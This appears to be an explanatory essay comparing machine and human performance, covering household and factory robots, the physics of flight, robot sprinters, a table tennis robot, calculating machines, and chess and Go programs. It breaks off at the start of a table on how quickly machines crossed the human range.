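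In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed more broadly that computers could already play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving in animals, so people do both without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not especially good at it. It seems harder than seeing and moving only because they have to concentrate on it.

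There are good reasons to doubt that the paradox is a general law. Its examples are hand-picked. They leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling light from dark, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. The evolutionary age of an ability is also a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Muscles and eyes are ancient, yet steam engines and telescopes surpassed them in force and light-gathering centuries before computers played draughts. A defender could reply, probably rightly, that force and light-gathering are simple quantities, whereas grasping depends on continuous control. But in that case the complexity of the control explains much of the difficulty, and evolutionary age is at best a rough sign of that complexity.

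Another possible explanation is a shortage of data. Developers of language models could train them on an enormous stock of text, but there was no comparable record of how it feels to pick up a sock. A person operating a pair of simple two-fingered grippers by remote control can fold a shirt, even with little or no sense of touch, so at least for that job, robots mostly lack the control rather than the hardware.

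If data is the bottleneck, more of it should help robots in places they have never been. Figure has tried this on a large scale, using videos of people doing everyday tasks that contributors record through a phone app. *Introducing Index* reports that every 1,000 hours of video includes 373 different tasks and 1,146 different objects, and that the app was taking in 30 minutes of video per second.

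### Chores in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published a test of what this data adds. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its robots had to tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials with a model trained on the human-behaviour data and 9% with a model trained without it. The two models had the same design and the same training on the chores, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data fairly well.

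A Korean account of Figure's page, 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, lists the counts:

| Chore | Without the human-behaviour data | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying 13–15 toys | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All trials | 35 of 420 | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The lower total is 8.3%, which Figure's chart rounds to 8% although its text gives 9%. A trial counted as a failure if even one toy or towel was missing from the basket at the end, if the robot ran out of time, or if somebody had to step in for safety. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, but Figure had trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using data from other places. The result therefore shows that three skills carried over to new surroundings, but it is little evidence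 of whether the robots could take on a fourth.

A trial counted as a success only if the robot handled every item, so the robots were better at single items than the totals suggest. If each towel had the same independent chance q of success, then q⁴ = 0.62 and q is about 0.89. The same reasoning gives about 0.94 for each toy. These are rough estimates, because real failures probably cluster in awkward rooms. Still, a robot with success rates this high on single items can look competent in a video and leave most living rooms unfinished.

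Figure's rivals were quick to compare its result with that of Sunday, an American start-up, which reported in July that its robot folded laundry in unfamiliar homes with 99.1% success. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, warns that the two results are not directly comparable, since Sunday counted single garments (778 of 785). At that rate, a run of four garments would succeed about 96% of the time and a load of 15 about 87%. Sunday's robot still appears considerably more reliable at folding, although each company tested its own machine, and Figure's also had to put the towels in a basket. According to the breakdown on humanoid.guide, Sunday's robot failed on one of 19 blouses, two of 54 pairs of leggings and none of 98 pairs of shorts.

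Sunday's co-founder Tony Zhao objected that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and that Figure's robot fails nearly half the time. 极客公园 adds that a household robot may handle fragile things and work around children and pets, so people can't leave it unsupervised if it succeeds only occasionally. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded a robot-control company, went further. He argued that a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place, so the 44% failure rate shows that learning by imitation doesn't generalise at all. That standard is too strict, because a robot that had learned nothing transferable would hardly have made 94 beds in rooms it had never entered. Zhao's objection is harder to answer, and Figure itself says that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

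The remaining disagreement is over whether more data will close the gap. Figure trained models on one, two, four and eight units of its data and found that their errors in predicting the next movement fell with each doubling. A curve fitted to the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. But three doublings are a short trend, and lower prediction error does not translate simply into finished chores. The robot is also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) notes that the robot in Figure's video took more than five minutes to fold four towels, a job that might take a person one minute.

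By December, Sunday's robot Memo had carried out 121 folding jobs in 20 customers' homes over several weeks, handling 1,860 garments without a hardware failure, as 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. For 99.8% of the working time, nobody was controlling it remotely. This figure does not show how many of the garments it folded well.

General-purpose AI may offer another way to give machines physical skill. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a research team that used a general model to develop control programs for a two-armed robot. The programs ran without the model and succeeded in 92% of trials across eight tasks. If skill at programming can produce manual skill in a machine, the abstract and physical abilities contrasted in Moravec's paradox are less separate than they seemed in 1988.

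### Factories and the human shape

A factory is easier for a robot than a home because the owner can arrange for parts to arrive in the same position every time. In 2025, BMW tested one of Figure's earlier humanoids at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. By Salvador's account, the robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 operating hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's 5G coverage.

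The plant is now testing a newer model, which moves components from containers into trolleys. "They're still slower than humans," Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, told the New York Times, adding that development is moving quickly (quoted in Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*).

Other robots are already faster than people at a single station. Xinhua describes one that cuts screw threads in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds per part, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. Robots can also be very reliable when the job barely changes. *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια* (Nikitas, 2026) reports that a robot from the French company Gobano Robotics folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.5%.

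Critics ask why a factory robot should look like a person. Ben Armstrong, who directs a research centre on manufacturing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Carscoops quotes General Motors' product chief, Sterling Anderson, who thinks hands are useful in a factory but that "it's not clear that legs are". Legs add weight and use energy just to keep the robot upright, and a robot on legs can fall over.

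The robots already in use support the critics. Five million industrial robots were at work worldwide in 2025, according to the industry federation's figures in Salvador's article, and hardly any were humanoids. Boston Dynamics, known for its humanoid Atlas, also makes Stretch, a box-unloading robot with one large arm on a wheeled base. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week. BMW's statement is therefore a poor test of whether machines can beat people at factory work. It compares workers with a machine whose designers gave up speed and simplicity in the hope that one body could do many jobs.

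That hope is more reasonable in a home. Figure's robots had to squeeze past furniture and walk around to the far side of the bed, whereas a wheeled base needs clear floor. A human-shaped robot may also learn better from recordings of people, since its arms and hands can copy the movements more directly. Fung notes that a skill does not simply transfer from one robot to another with different joints and sensors. Even so, Sunday's Memo, which has wheels instead of legs, has folded its 1,860 garments.

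## Speed: aircraft, running robots and reaction times

In 1829 the steam locomotive *Rocket* reached about 48 km/h, slightly faster than anyone has ever run. Aircraft outpaced birds in level flight about eight years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903. In both cases engineers gained speed by not copying the way animals move. Machines that run on two legs or swing a racket did not beat top athletes until the mid-2020s, because they need balance and timing that a locomotive does not.

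### Why aircraft outpace birds

A wing holds up a bird or an aircraft by pushing air downwards. The upward force on the wing, called lift, is

L = ½ρv²SC_L

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed through it and S is the area of the wings. C_L, the lift coefficient, depends mainly on the shape of the wing and the angle at which it meets the air. Speed appears squared because a faster wing meets more air each second and also pushes that air down faster.

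In level flight the lift equals the weight W, so

v = √(2(W/S) / (ρC_L))

Engineers call W/S, the weight carried by each square metre of wing, the wing loading. A high wing loading forces a bird or an aircraft to fly fast, and so does thin air. Here are typical values for a wandering albatross near the sea and a Boeing 747-400 partway through a long flight, with a lift coefficient of 0.55 for both:

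| | Albatross | Boeing 747-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 8.7 kg | 350,000 kg |
| Wing area | 0.61 m² | 525 m² |
| Wing loading | 140 N/m² | 6,500 N/m² |
| Air density | 1.225 kg/m³ (sea level) | 0.38 kg/m³ (10.7 km up) |
| Speed from the equation | 20 m/s (73 km/h) | 250 m/s (900 km/h) |

The result for the 747 is close to its real cruising speed. The albatross figure is only a rough guide, because the bird constantly changes its speed and lift coefficient as it soars. The twelvefold difference in speed is the product of a factor of 6.8 from wing loading and a factor of 1.8 from the thin air.

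Much of the difference in wing loading comes from size. If a bird doubled in every dimension, it would weigh eight times as much but have only four times the wing area, so its wing loading would double. The 747's wingspan is about 21 times the albatross's. An albatross enlarged to that span would have to cruise at about 340 km/h, if it could fly.

A bird couldn't fly as fast as a 747 because its muscles would be too weak. At cruising speed, a 747 needs thrust equal to about one-seventeenth of its weight. Thrust times speed gives about 50 megawatts, or 145 watts per kilogram of aircraft. Muscle peaks at 100–300 watts per kilogram, and flight muscle makes up about a sixth of a typical bird, so the whole bird has at most 50 watts per kilogram, and only briefly. The heaviest birds that fly today weigh around 20 kg. The fastest level flight that biologists have reliably measured in a bird is about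 112 km/h, by a common swift. A peregrine falcon can exceed 300 km/h, but only in a dive, when gravity supplies the power.

### Wings that don't flap

A bird's wings have to provide both lift and thrust. The downstroke pushes air down and backwards, and then the wing has to stop and come back up, so it must be light enough for the muscles to swing and flexible enough to change shape during each beat. Many early inventors tried to copy this flapping, but in 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a craft with a fixed wing for lift and separate paddles for thrust.

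Once the wing no longer had to flap, engineers could make it rigid, load it heavily and fill it with fuel. They could also replace the engine without changing how the wing worked. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower and turned two propellers. Jet engines later made fast flight at high altitude practical, partly because they compress the thin air before they burn fuel in it. Birds also fly faster in thin air, but they need more power to fly there and get less oxygen with each breath.

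The heavy wing loading that makes an airliner fast also makes it hard to land. A 747 that weighed 285 tonnes on arrival and kept its cruising lift coefficient would have to touch down at about 450 km/h. Pilots extend flaps, which raise the lift coefficient to around 1.4 and reduce the landing speed to about 280 km/h, but the aircraft still needs a long runway, while a pigeon can land on a window ledge. Aircraft fly far faster than birds but haven't matched them at slow flight in tight spaces. Airports have runways, so this limitation rarely matters to passengers.

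### Running robots

A humanoid robot's legs have to both hold its body up and push it forward, two jobs that Cayley separated in his aircraft designs. Each leg also has to stop and swing back for the next step. Wheels would be much faster on a track. A robot that outruns people on legs is therefore better evidence of how well engineers can now control an unstable body at speed than of how fast machines can travel.

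Progress in 2026 was very quick:

| | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Half-marathon (21.1 km)** | | |
| Winning robot, April 2025 | 2:40:42 | 2.2 m/s |
| Human record | 57:20 | 6.1 m/s |
| Winning robot, April 2026 | 50:26 | 7.0 m/s |
| **100 metres** | | |
| Winning robot, August 2025 | 21.50 s | 4.7 m/s |
| Human record | 9.58 s | 10.4 m/s |
| Robot in a heat, 22 August 2026 | 9.39 s | 10.6 m/s |
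| Same robot, 25 August | 8.86 s | 11.3 m/s |
| Same robot in the final, 26 August | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s |

Both half-marathons took place in Beijing. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that in the first, operators had to guide most of the robots throughout, and only six teams finished. The 2026 winner, Lightning, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, steered itself and beat the time that the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon the month before. The Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots navigated autonomously and people controlled the rest remotely. One robot fell at the start line and another bumped into a barrier.

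A remotely controlled robot, also from Honor, crossed the line before Lightning, in 48:19, but the scoring rules favoured autonomy and gave Lightning the championship. This suggests that a human operator could still improve the result, but the two runs differed in more than their steering, so the gap of about two minutes is not a reliable measure of what the operator added.

Over such a distance, heat limits the motors. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current through its windings, but the heat grows with the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. Honor engineer Du Xiaodi told the Associated Press that Lightning had a powerful liquid-cooling system and that the company had modelled the robot's 95 cm legs on those of outstanding athletes. The robot was 169 cm tall, so its legs were longer for its height than most people's.

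The sprints were part of the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, set all three 2026 sprint times in the table. Lightning came second in the first heat in 9.47 seconds, also faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record at Beijing games* (2026). The same article gives Tiangong Ultra's winning time in 2025 as 21.50 seconds, but Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026), the source for the final, puts the best time of 2025 at "over 12 seconds", so the size of the year's improvement is uncertain.

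If the slower figure is right, the best robots went from slower than many healthy adults to faster than all of them in a year. Getting from a slow jog to a world-class sprint still took two decades, since Honda's humanoid ASIMO was already running at 6 km/h in 2005. The one-year jump seems to support MIRI's claim that machines vastly outstrip people soon after they can do a task at all, but the two decades count against it. The robots' lead is also only 11% in average speed, which is far smaller than an aircraft's lead over a bird.

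### How the robot beat Bolt

A runner's speed is the length of each step multiplied by the number of steps per second:

speed = step length × step rate

In 2009 Bolt covered 100 metres in 41 steps. From a review of the race video, AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra appeared to take more than 50 in its first record run, the one that lasted 9.39 seconds. The robot stood still for almost a full second after the signal. Leaving out the time before each runner moved, the comparison is roughly:

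| | Bolt, 2009 | Tiangong Ultra, 9.39 s run |
|---|---|---|
| Time in motion | 9.43 s | about 8.4 s |
| Steps | 41 | 50 or slightly more |
| Average step length | 2.44 m | about 2 m |
| Average step rate | 4.3 per second | about 6 per second |
| Average speed in motion | 10.6 m/s | about 11.9 m/s |

The robot's steps were nearly a fifth shorter than Bolt's, but it took them almost 40% faster.

Electric motors suit this way of running. A muscle can only pull, so a leg needs opposing muscles that alternately contract and relax. A motor sits at the joint and can turn either way, Park Hae-won, head of a humanoid robot laboratory at the Korean institute KAIST, told AsiaOne. Tiangong Ultra's developer also made the torso and waist lighter and improved the motors and control software. Short steps may also help the robots balance. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in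 Thailand, thinks they would fall if their strides became too wide.

Leg length still matters because a runner can push only while a foot is on the ground, and during that time the body moves forward by roughly the length of the leg. Longer legs therefore allow more time to push at a given speed. If the body travels one metre during each contact, the runner has about 0.083 seconds to push at 12 m/s and only 0.069 seconds at 14.5 m/s. Before the games, Honor lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 cm to 1.05 metres, and Chinese state media reported that the robot then reached a peak of 14.5 m/s in a test run of 9.32 seconds. Bolt peaked at a little over 12 m/s. Robots with shorter legs can also run fast. TechSpot's *Unitree shows off its new Superman robot* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Unitree gives a top speed of 12.66 m/s for a prototype with legs of only 0.85 metres.

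The robot started much more slowly than Bolt. Bolt reacted in 0.146 seconds and used starting blocks to drive forwards from a crouch. Tiangong Ultra started upright without blocks, and in the 9.39-second run it apparently did not detect the starting signal at first. Iain Hunter, an exercise scientist at Brigham Young University, estimated that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds ahead of it. But even world-class sprinters tire and slow down in the last 20 metres, while the robot held its top speed to the finish.

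It then ran into a padded wall. Stopping is a hard control problem. To halt from 12 m/s within 20 metres, a runner has to decelerate at 3.6 m/s² on average, more than a third of the acceleration due to gravity. The runner has to lean back by about 20 degrees and land each foot well ahead of the body to avoid toppling forwards. The biomechanics expert Matt Bundle pointed out that a good top speed is of little use to somebody who ends up with broken bones. But engineers have no reason to work on stopping if the run is timed only to the finish line.

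Roboticists were unimpressed by a humanoid robot's 100m run partly because the course was known, Popa (2026) writes in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*. Events in other lanes should not affect what the robot does, and it can repeat nearly the same step dozens of times. Jamkrajang said she would be more impressed by a robot that could change direction, or notice an obstacle and slow down, than by one that ran a little faster.

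### A table tennis robot

Table tennis players must continually change their plans. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that the ball can exceed 20 m/s and often flies for less than a quarter of a second between shots. Their robot, Ace, from Sony's research division Sony AI, is a specialised machine with an arm on a sliding base at one end of the table.

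Ace can start to respond much sooner than a person. In April 2025 it took about 10 milliseconds to detect the ball, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), and the arm's delay in following commands adds only a few more. Bolt, who was waiting for a signal, needed 146 milliseconds to start moving. A ball at 20 m/s travels 20 cm in 10 milliseconds and 2.9 metres in 146 milliseconds, slightly more than the length of the table. A person who waited to see a fast ball before moving would usually be too late, so good players also predict the shot from the way the opponent moves. Ace has time to wait for better information before it swings.

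Ace, Sony AI's table tennis robot, tracks the ball's position with nine cameras. Each camera measures the direction to the ball, and a computer finds the point where the lines from different cameras meet. Ace must also measure the spin, because a spinning ball curves in the air and bounces differently. Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) describes three further camera units for this, with moving mirrors that keep the ball in view. Their sensors record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete pictures at fixed intervals, so they can follow fast-moving markings on the ball with little blur.

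A neural network called a policy turns this information into movements. Sony AI trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulation, where the robot can miss many balls without wearing out its gears. The simulated robot tries a movement and receives a reward based on how well it returns the ball. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make well-rewarded movements more likely. A second network, the critic, helps during training by estimating how much reward is still to come.

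With this method, the policy may learn to exploit a mistake in the simulation. Mukai and colleagues therefore measured how each joint of the real arm responded to commands. At a racket speed of 22 m/s, the racket trailed its target by 12.8 cm, a delay of just under 6 milliseconds. They included such delays in the simulation so that the policy could learn to allow for them. The arm must be very precise because, by their calculation, an error of 0.003 radians (less than a fifth of a degree) in the racket's angle can move the landing point by 10 cm.

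The arm has eight joints, two sliding and six rotating. It needs three to place the racket, two to tilt it correctly, and three to control the speed and direction of the shot. It can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds. Two Japanese league players averaged 1.01 seconds between their shots in match rallies, with a minimum of 0.67. The engineers had aimed for a racket speed of 20 m/s because elite players reach that in a smash. The arm is therefore only about as fast as a top player's, and the big difference is in reaction time.

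Ace can plan its serves in advance because a serve is the one shot that does not depend on what the opponent has just done. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) describes serves that a program plans in simulation and the arm then performs without correcting its movement along the way. These serves spin the ball at up to 550 radians per second, or about 88 turns per second, and won the point directly in up to 21% of attempts in matches.

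### Ace against professionals

Sony AI first tested Ace in official matches in April 2025 and published the results in *Nature* a year later. Ace played five elite players and two professionals. The elite players each had more than ten years of experience and trained an average of 20 hours a week. Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players. It lost to both professionals, though it took one game from one of them.

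Ace could also return balls that clipped the net and changed course, which are rare and hard to simulate, by altering its swing in time. Unlike the sprint, this required a change of plan, although Ace has a narrow range of plans, all of which end with the racket hitting the ball.

Sony AI then improved the robot mainly by retraining it. The new policy is about twice the size of the old one and learned from shots that people had played in earlier matches. It can aim in three directions with three kinds of spin, and Ace varies these to make its shots harder to predict. The retraining also added a reward for moving early to the predicted point of contact. Engineers fitted two stronger motors, removed more than 4 kg from the base and cut the time taken to detect the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds.

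In December 2025 Ace won its first game against a professional, and between February and April 2026 it faced eight more of them, all with a current or recent world ranking. Sony AI gives these results, with separate rankings for men and women:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | External umpires | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | yes | 100% |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | yes | 100% |
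| Tonin Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | yes | 33% |
| Fumiya Igarashi | 211 (men) | yes | 50% |
| Maki Shiomi | 32 (women) | no | 75%, then 100% three weeks later |
| Shunsuke Okano | 179 (men) | no | 100% |
| Takako Nagao | 195 (women) | no | 100% |
| Daito Ono | 296 (men) | no | 0% |

Sony AI writes in its main text that licensed umpires were at all the matches, but a note to its table lists five of the nine sessions, two of them against Shiomi, as internal assessments without external umpires. Mukai and colleagues also give a different count, of nine professionals played and eight beaten.

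The umpired matches against four players provide the strongest evidence. Ace beat two highly ranked women every time, but won half of its matches or fewer against each of the two men. Ono, whose best ranking was the lowest of all eight players, won every match against it. Each person played only a few matches, so these results could easily change, but they do not show that Ace dominates professional table tennis. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She expected men with better serves or more power to break through its defence. A related reason for its losses, based on Sony AI's own measurements, is that Ace cannot match the professionals' most extreme spin, although it hits the ball about as fast as they do.

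Ace also benefited from playing opponents who had never faced it before. Hirano said she could not use her usual tactics of guessing what an opponent expected or trying to break an opponent's spirit. She found its shots hard to read because it moved quickly into position, stopped, and then hit the ball. A professional who practised against Ace for a month might find a weakness that nobody could find in a best-of-three match. Mukai and colleagues think the present hardware could beat the world's top man after more training, though they acknowledge that the best players' ability to adapt may prevent it.

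The playing conditions also favor the robot. Players may not enter its side of the court, and the two sides never change ends. A feeder places the ball in a small cup beside the racket for each serve. Ace serves one-handed under an exception in the rules for players with physical disabilities. Its returns are still impressive, but a human player can also walk into an unfamiliar hall, adjust to the lighting and pick the ball up off the floor.

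The humanoids that played table tennis at the Beijing games had similar help. They had no cameras of their own and relied on ten around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

Tennis is harder on a robot's legs, because it has to run, stop and turn to reach the ball. At the same games, a humanoid from the company Galbot played singles against the former tennis champion Zheng Jie, as Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) reports. It traded forehands and backhands with her and returned some of her slices. Then she hit a high, looping ball that forced it from side to side, and it lost its balance and fell on its back, but got up within seconds.

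## Calculation and games

Machines beat people at arithmetic and chess long before they could outrun a sprinter or return a serve. Arithmetic came first because it breaks down into small steps that need no judgement.

### From clerks to computers

Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the production of new logarithm tables so that a few mathematicians chose the formulas and several dozen workers only added and subtracted. Observatories and armies later employed human computers in much the same way. Once people had divided a calculation this finely, a machine could take over the simplest steps.

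Calculating machines took a long time to become very useful. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimates that inventors had built fewer than 100 working calculators before 1800. The first to sell in any number, the arithmometer of 1820, was as big as an upright piano. Nordhaus tried a version of it and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. By 1909 the American manufacturer Burroughs was reporting that a clerk using its adding machine could do in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. Burroughs had a commercial interest in the claim, but a sixfold gain is plausible.

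A skilled user of the abacus, a much older tool, could still keep up with an electric calculator. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan needed 120. Both men had to enter every number by hand, which limited how much a faster mechanism could help. Electronic computers could carry out a long calculation without someone entering numbers at each step. ENIAC, which the US Army unveiled the same year, calculated the path of a shell in about 30 seconds, a task that took a person with a desk calculator around 20 hours.

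Nordhaus put all these methods on one scale, where a speed of 1 means adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in 80. A million units of calculation are therefore what a person does in a million seconds, or 278 hours. These are his medians for each period:

| | Speed (by hand = 1) | Cost of a million units, in 2006 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 |
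| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 0.03 |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 0.00000000014 |

By his overall estimate, computing speed rose about two trillion-fold from 1850 to 2006, and cost fell about seven trillion-fold. A calculation that took a computer one second in 2006 would have taken a person 65,000 years. Nearly all of the progress came after about 1944. Before then, computing improved by roughly 3% a year, close to the average for the whole economy.

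The scale compares different kinds of work, since the early figures mostly measure addition and the late ones measure programs for jobs such as image recognition and weather modelling. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three, but that hardly matters in a total change of two trillion times. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) reports that costs have kept falling since Nordhaus wrote, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

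### Neurons and processors

A neuron sends at most about 200 signals a second, and an ordinary desktop processor runs at 3.5 billion cycles a second. The processor's rate is about 17.5 million times higher, but that doesn't by itself mean that a computer thinks that many times as fast as a person.

A processor cycle is different from a neuron's signal. In one cycle, a processor core performs a handful of simple operations, while a neuron combines inputs from thousands of others before it fires. The brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once. If each fired once a second and passed its signal to 5,000 others, the brain would handle about 430 trillion signals every second. Nobody knows how many arithmetic operations one of those signals equals, so this figure doesn't give a ratio of thinking speeds either.

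The brain has to work in parallel because its parts are slow. A person can recognise a familiar object in about half a second, which leaves time for at most 100 neural signals in sequence. A processor gets through 1.75 billion cycles in the same time. This speed is a huge advantage in a long calculation where each step depends on the result of the previous one, but a much smaller advantage in a task that divides into many small parts.

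The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people's behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second across tasks as varied as typing, movement and memory. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only what changes the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. A fast typist conveys about 10 bits a second by producing about ten characters a second, each carrying roughly one bit because most letters in English text are easy to guess from the ones before.

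This rate leaves out the work that goes into choosing what to do, so it doesn't measure speed of thought. A chess program that picks one of 32 possible moves conveys at most five bits. If it takes ten seconds, its rate is at most half a bit a second, one-twentieth of the typist's, although it may have examined a hundred million positions in that time.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A conventional chess program examines those positions in roughly this way:

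1. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. The result is a branching structure called a search tree.
2. At some depth it stops and gives each final position a score. Early programs mainly counted material, with a pawn worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine, and added adjustments for matters such as the safety of the king.
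3. It works backwards from these scores, assuming that it will choose the highest-scoring move at each of its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest.
4. It plays the move with the best resulting score, or searches one level deeper if there is time.

With 35 legal moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means scoring 35⁸ positions, or 2.25 trillion. Programs therefore prune the tree of possible moves, skipping branches that cannot affect the decision.

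Suppose a chess program has examined move A and found that the opponent's best reply leaves the program half a point ahead. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines costs it a knight and leaves it three points behind. Since the opponent can always take the knight, B is already worse than A, and the program can skip the 34 other replies the opponent may have. If the program always happens to examine the best moves first, this method cuts the number of positions from 2.25 trillion to about three million and still finds the same move. Modern programs also skip moves that merely look unpromising, which lets them search much deeper but risks missing a surprising sacrifice.

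Faster hardware explains only part of the improvement in chess programs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes matches between older and newer versions of the program Stockfish with different amounts of thinking time. It attributes 30–50% of the progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms, though the result may hold only for fast games.

### Learning Go by self-play

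This approach worked poorly in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead gives 3.9 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Scoring the positions was even harder. All the stones are alike, and whether a group is strong or doomed may depend on a fight 50 moves later, so nobody could write a good scoring formula.

The company DeepMind solved this by having a program learn the scoring. Its AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, a year later, used no human games at all. It started with a neural network with random weights. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move, P, and an estimate of who will win. The program then explores the tree one path at a time, and at each position on the way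 it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result the program has found so far after that move, N is the number of times it has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes but the search has hardly tried. It shrinks as n grows, so the program gradually comes to rely on what it has found.

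With search, the program usually chooses better moves than the network would suggest on its own. DeepMind used these better moves to train the network. After each game of self-play, an algorithm adjusted the network so that its move probabilities were closer to the search's choices and its estimates of who would win were closer to the actual result. The improved network then guided a better search, which provided better examples to learn from. After three days and nearly five million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

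Self-play has since changed chess programs too. Stockfish's developers replaced its handwritten scoring formula with a small neural network. For version 19, released in 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

Programs built with these methods can have odd weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding one of its large groups of stones, a plan that most human players would have noticed. Researchers had helped him beforehand by training another program to search for weaknesses.

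### Carlsen against Stockfish

Chess players measure strength with the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a player who is 200 points stronger expects 0.76.

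The best human rating in December 2026 was Magnus Carlsen's 2804, his lowest since 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). In May, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its list for fast games. The difference is 988 points, so Carlsen's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^2.47) = 0.0034

That is about one point in 300 games, which he could earn with two draws and 298 losses.

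The two ratings come from separate pools, so this is only an illustration. Elo ratings compare players who face each other, directly or through common opponents. If CCRL added 500 points to every program's rating, the predictions for games between programs would stay the same, but Carlsen's chances would appear much lower. Stockfish also earned its rating in games with two minutes per side plus one second per move, while Carlsen earned his in games lasting several hours. Ratings vary even between lists from the same testers. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one chess variant with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another.

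It isn't clear whether CCRL's ratings are too high or too low by human standards. In the forum discussion *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019), one participant argued that they are too low, so a program rated 2800 would beat a person rated 2800. Carlsen could expect to score about one point in 1,000 games if the list underrates Stockfish by 200 points, and one in 94 if it overrates Stockfish by 200. An unaided human would lose badly in either case, but these figures don't show whether a person could still improve the program's play as its partner.

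### Crossing the human range

Machines passed through the range of human ability at very different speeds. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, collected historical results for several tasks:

| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
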